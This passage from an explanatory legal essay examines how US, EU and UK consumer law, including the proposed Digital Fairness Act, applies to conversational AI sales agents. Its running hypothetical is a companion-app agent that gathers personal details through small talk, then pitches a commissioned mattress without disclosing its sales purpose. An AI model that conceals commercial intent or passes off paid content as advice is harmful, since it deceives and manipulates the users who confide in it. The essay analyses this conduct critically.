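The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, left both of these provisions in place. It mainly changed the timetable for high-risk AI systems, as Morrison Foerster note, and a sales chatbot is not usually high-risk.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It keeps the directive's substance, including the rules on misleading omissions and the practices in Annex I. It is not yet law. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation entered into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

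Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chat window is an online interface, but it is uncertain whether the ban would cover what an agent says as well as the buttons around the text. The Commission could itself investigate some widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

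The most relevant provision is Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that this duty applies even if the consumer has told the agent to buy things without asking. An agent that earns commissions would therefore have to stop and ask whenever it proposed a contract that would earn it one, while an agent funded by subscriptions could proceed without asking.

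This rule probably wouldn't apply to the mattress agent, because it only provides a link and leaves the purchase to the user. If the operator let the agent place the order, the rule would apply, but only when the agent proposed the contract. By then the agent would already have asked all its questions and might have made its pitch. The proposal's rules for influencers are stricter and would require them to label every commercial communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". But the definition of an influencer refers to traders who use their popularity with an audience, which doesn't fit an agent talking privately to one person.

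### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom replaced its version of the EU rules in April 2025 with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Traders must still identify the commercial intent of a practice if the context doesn't make it apparent, and a caller must still disclose the purpose of a sales call at the start. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies without going to court. The UK has no general law requiring disclosure that a conversational agent is a machine.

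UK law also requires publishers to disclose paid-for editorial content. Dzhingarov (2026) argues in *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI* that these disclosures should be machine-readable, because people increasingly get information through AI assistants. An assistant summarising a paid article about mattresses could easily leave out the disclosure and present an advertisement as advice, even if it earned nothing from doing so.

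### Which rules reach a text chat

| Rule | Applies to | What the seller must disclose, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most US businesses, any medium | Whatever is needed to avoid deception, in some cases from the first contact | Usually an order for a first violation; over $50,000 per violation for breaking the order |
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Sales calls | The sales purpose, promptly | Over $50,000 per violation |
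| California bot law | Bots online | That it is a bot; no exact moment | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| New York companion law | Companion chatbots | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | $15,000 a day |
| California companion law | Companion chatbots | That it is artificial, if people might be misled | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their losses if higher |
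| EU Consumer Rights Directive, Article 8(5) | Sales calls | The commercial purpose, at the beginning | Set by each country; at least 4% of turnover in some cross-border cases |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any trader, any medium | The commercial intent, in time for the consumer's decision | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | That it is AI, by the first interaction | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
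| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system | Nothing; it bans harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Act of 2024 | Any trader, any medium | The commercial intent, unless apparent | 10% of worldwide turnover |

An operator in New York or the EU must therefore disclose at or near the start of a conversation that the agent is a machine. In a text chat, the law sets no fixed deadline for disclosing that the agent is there to sell, so a regulator has to argue afterwards that the disclosure came too late.

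The next table applies these rules to the mattress conversation, assuming that the app counts as a companion under New York law, that it isn't obvious the agent is software, and that the agent makes both disclosures at the same point.

| Both disclosures come | User in New York | User in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Lawful, if the agent mentions the commission again beside its recommendation | Lawful, if the wording is clear and covers how the operator will use her answers |
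| Pivot (seventh turn) | Breaks the companion law; the late sales-purpose disclosure is a risk if the app attracted her by hiding that it sells things | Breaks Article 50(1); the sales-purpose disclosure may be untimely |
| Purchase link (eighth turn) | Also likely to be deceptive, because she heard a paid recommendation as advice | Also likely to be a misleading omission |
| Never | Breaks the companion law and is very likely to be deceptive | Breaks Article 50(1) and is very likely to be a misleading omission |

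Some of these results would change if the agent telephoned her and held the same conversation aloud. In both places, it would then have to disclose its sales purpose at or near the start of the call, and waiting until it turned to the pitch would break the rule regardless of the effect on her.

Treating phone and text differently made some sense when legislators wrote the rules, because a call interrupts people and presses them to reply, while a written advertisement could not ask them questions. A conversational agent is as unobtrusive as a written advertisement but can get people to talk about themselves as well as a caller can.

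### Little enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalised a company for using a chatbot that hid its sales purpose behind small talk. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had broken consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, but the case did not concern a chatbot that sells products. The FTC's 2025 orders to companion chatbot companies only required them to provide information. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational sales agents, over its promises to the businesses that bought them.

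The closest precedent is a 2014 case in which the FTC accused a British company, JDI Dating, of sending new users messages from fake, computer-generated profiles. Users had to buy a membership to reply. The company agreed to pay more than $600,000. The messages hid both that no real person was interested and that their purpose was to sell memberships, so the FTC did not have to decide whether hiding only one would have been unlawful.

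The lack of cases does not show that companies are complying, because users can't complain about a commission they never learn about, and outsiders can rarely detect one. Nor has any case tested the hardest legal issue, which is whether friendly questions can themselves be a deceptive first contact.

### Objections from business

Companies object that general laws against deception already cover these practices. Before the Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued that such an act would merely duplicate existing rules. It pointed out that EU consumer law rests on principles designed to adapt to new practices without constant new legislation. The mattress conversation partly supports this view, since Article 7(2) probably applies to it.

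Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but argues that it has spread anyway. Regulators have had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment in each case. The rule for telephone calls shows how much simpler enforcement could be. To prove a breach of Article 8(5), an authority needs little more than a recording of the first few seconds of the call, whereas under Article 7(2) it has to argue about what an average consumer would have decided.

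A more practical objection is the cost to the seller. In Cetient's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the dissenting judge complained that the FTC had not considered the card's likely side effects on the company or less onerous alternatives. Britannica had offered to use an ordinary business card that fully identified the salesman, together with a spoken explanation of why he had come. An early notice might well cost an operator sales. Some of those losses would come from people who did not want to confide in a seller, and avoiding those losses is a poor reason to keep them uninformed. A chat agent can also provide Britannica's milder alternative at almost no cost by stating its purpose in its own words in its first message.

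Domínguez de Olazábal makes the opposite complaint, that the proposed Act leaves people to protect themselves. For addictive features, it would mostly require companies to provide an off switch, and she fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made difficult to navigate. Her concern also applies to sales disclosures, since the warning and labels in the e-book experiment changed few people's choices. On this view, legislators should also limit what an agent may do with what people confide in it, as Utah has for mental health chatbots.

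### Free speech

In the United States, a law that requires companies to disclose information must also satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that the government may require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A required statement such as "I earn a commission if you buy this" would fit that description well.

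Small talk is a harder case because it isn't obviously advertising. The FTC's 2015 policy statement covers only commercial speech, according to one of its footnotes, and a company could argue that a question about someone's bedtime is ordinary conversation, which the Constitution protects more strongly. A regulator could reply that the operator designed the question to help sell mattresses. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company behind Character.ai.

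*Riley* (1988) suggests that a law requiring a short statement of what the speaker is there to do is easier to defend in court than one requiring a detailed account of the speaker's finances. The Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers disclose, before asking for money, how much of their past collections had gone to charity. But it noted that the state could require them to disclose that they were professionals.

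Bot laws may also threaten anonymity. In 2018, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to an early version of California's bill, partly because people accused of being bots might have had to identify themselves to prove they were human. Legislators then narrowed the bill. The final law's intent requirement helps protect poets and satirists who use bots, but also makes the law easier for sellers to avoid. A law limited to agents that earn money from a sale would not need this requirement, because it would not apply to them.
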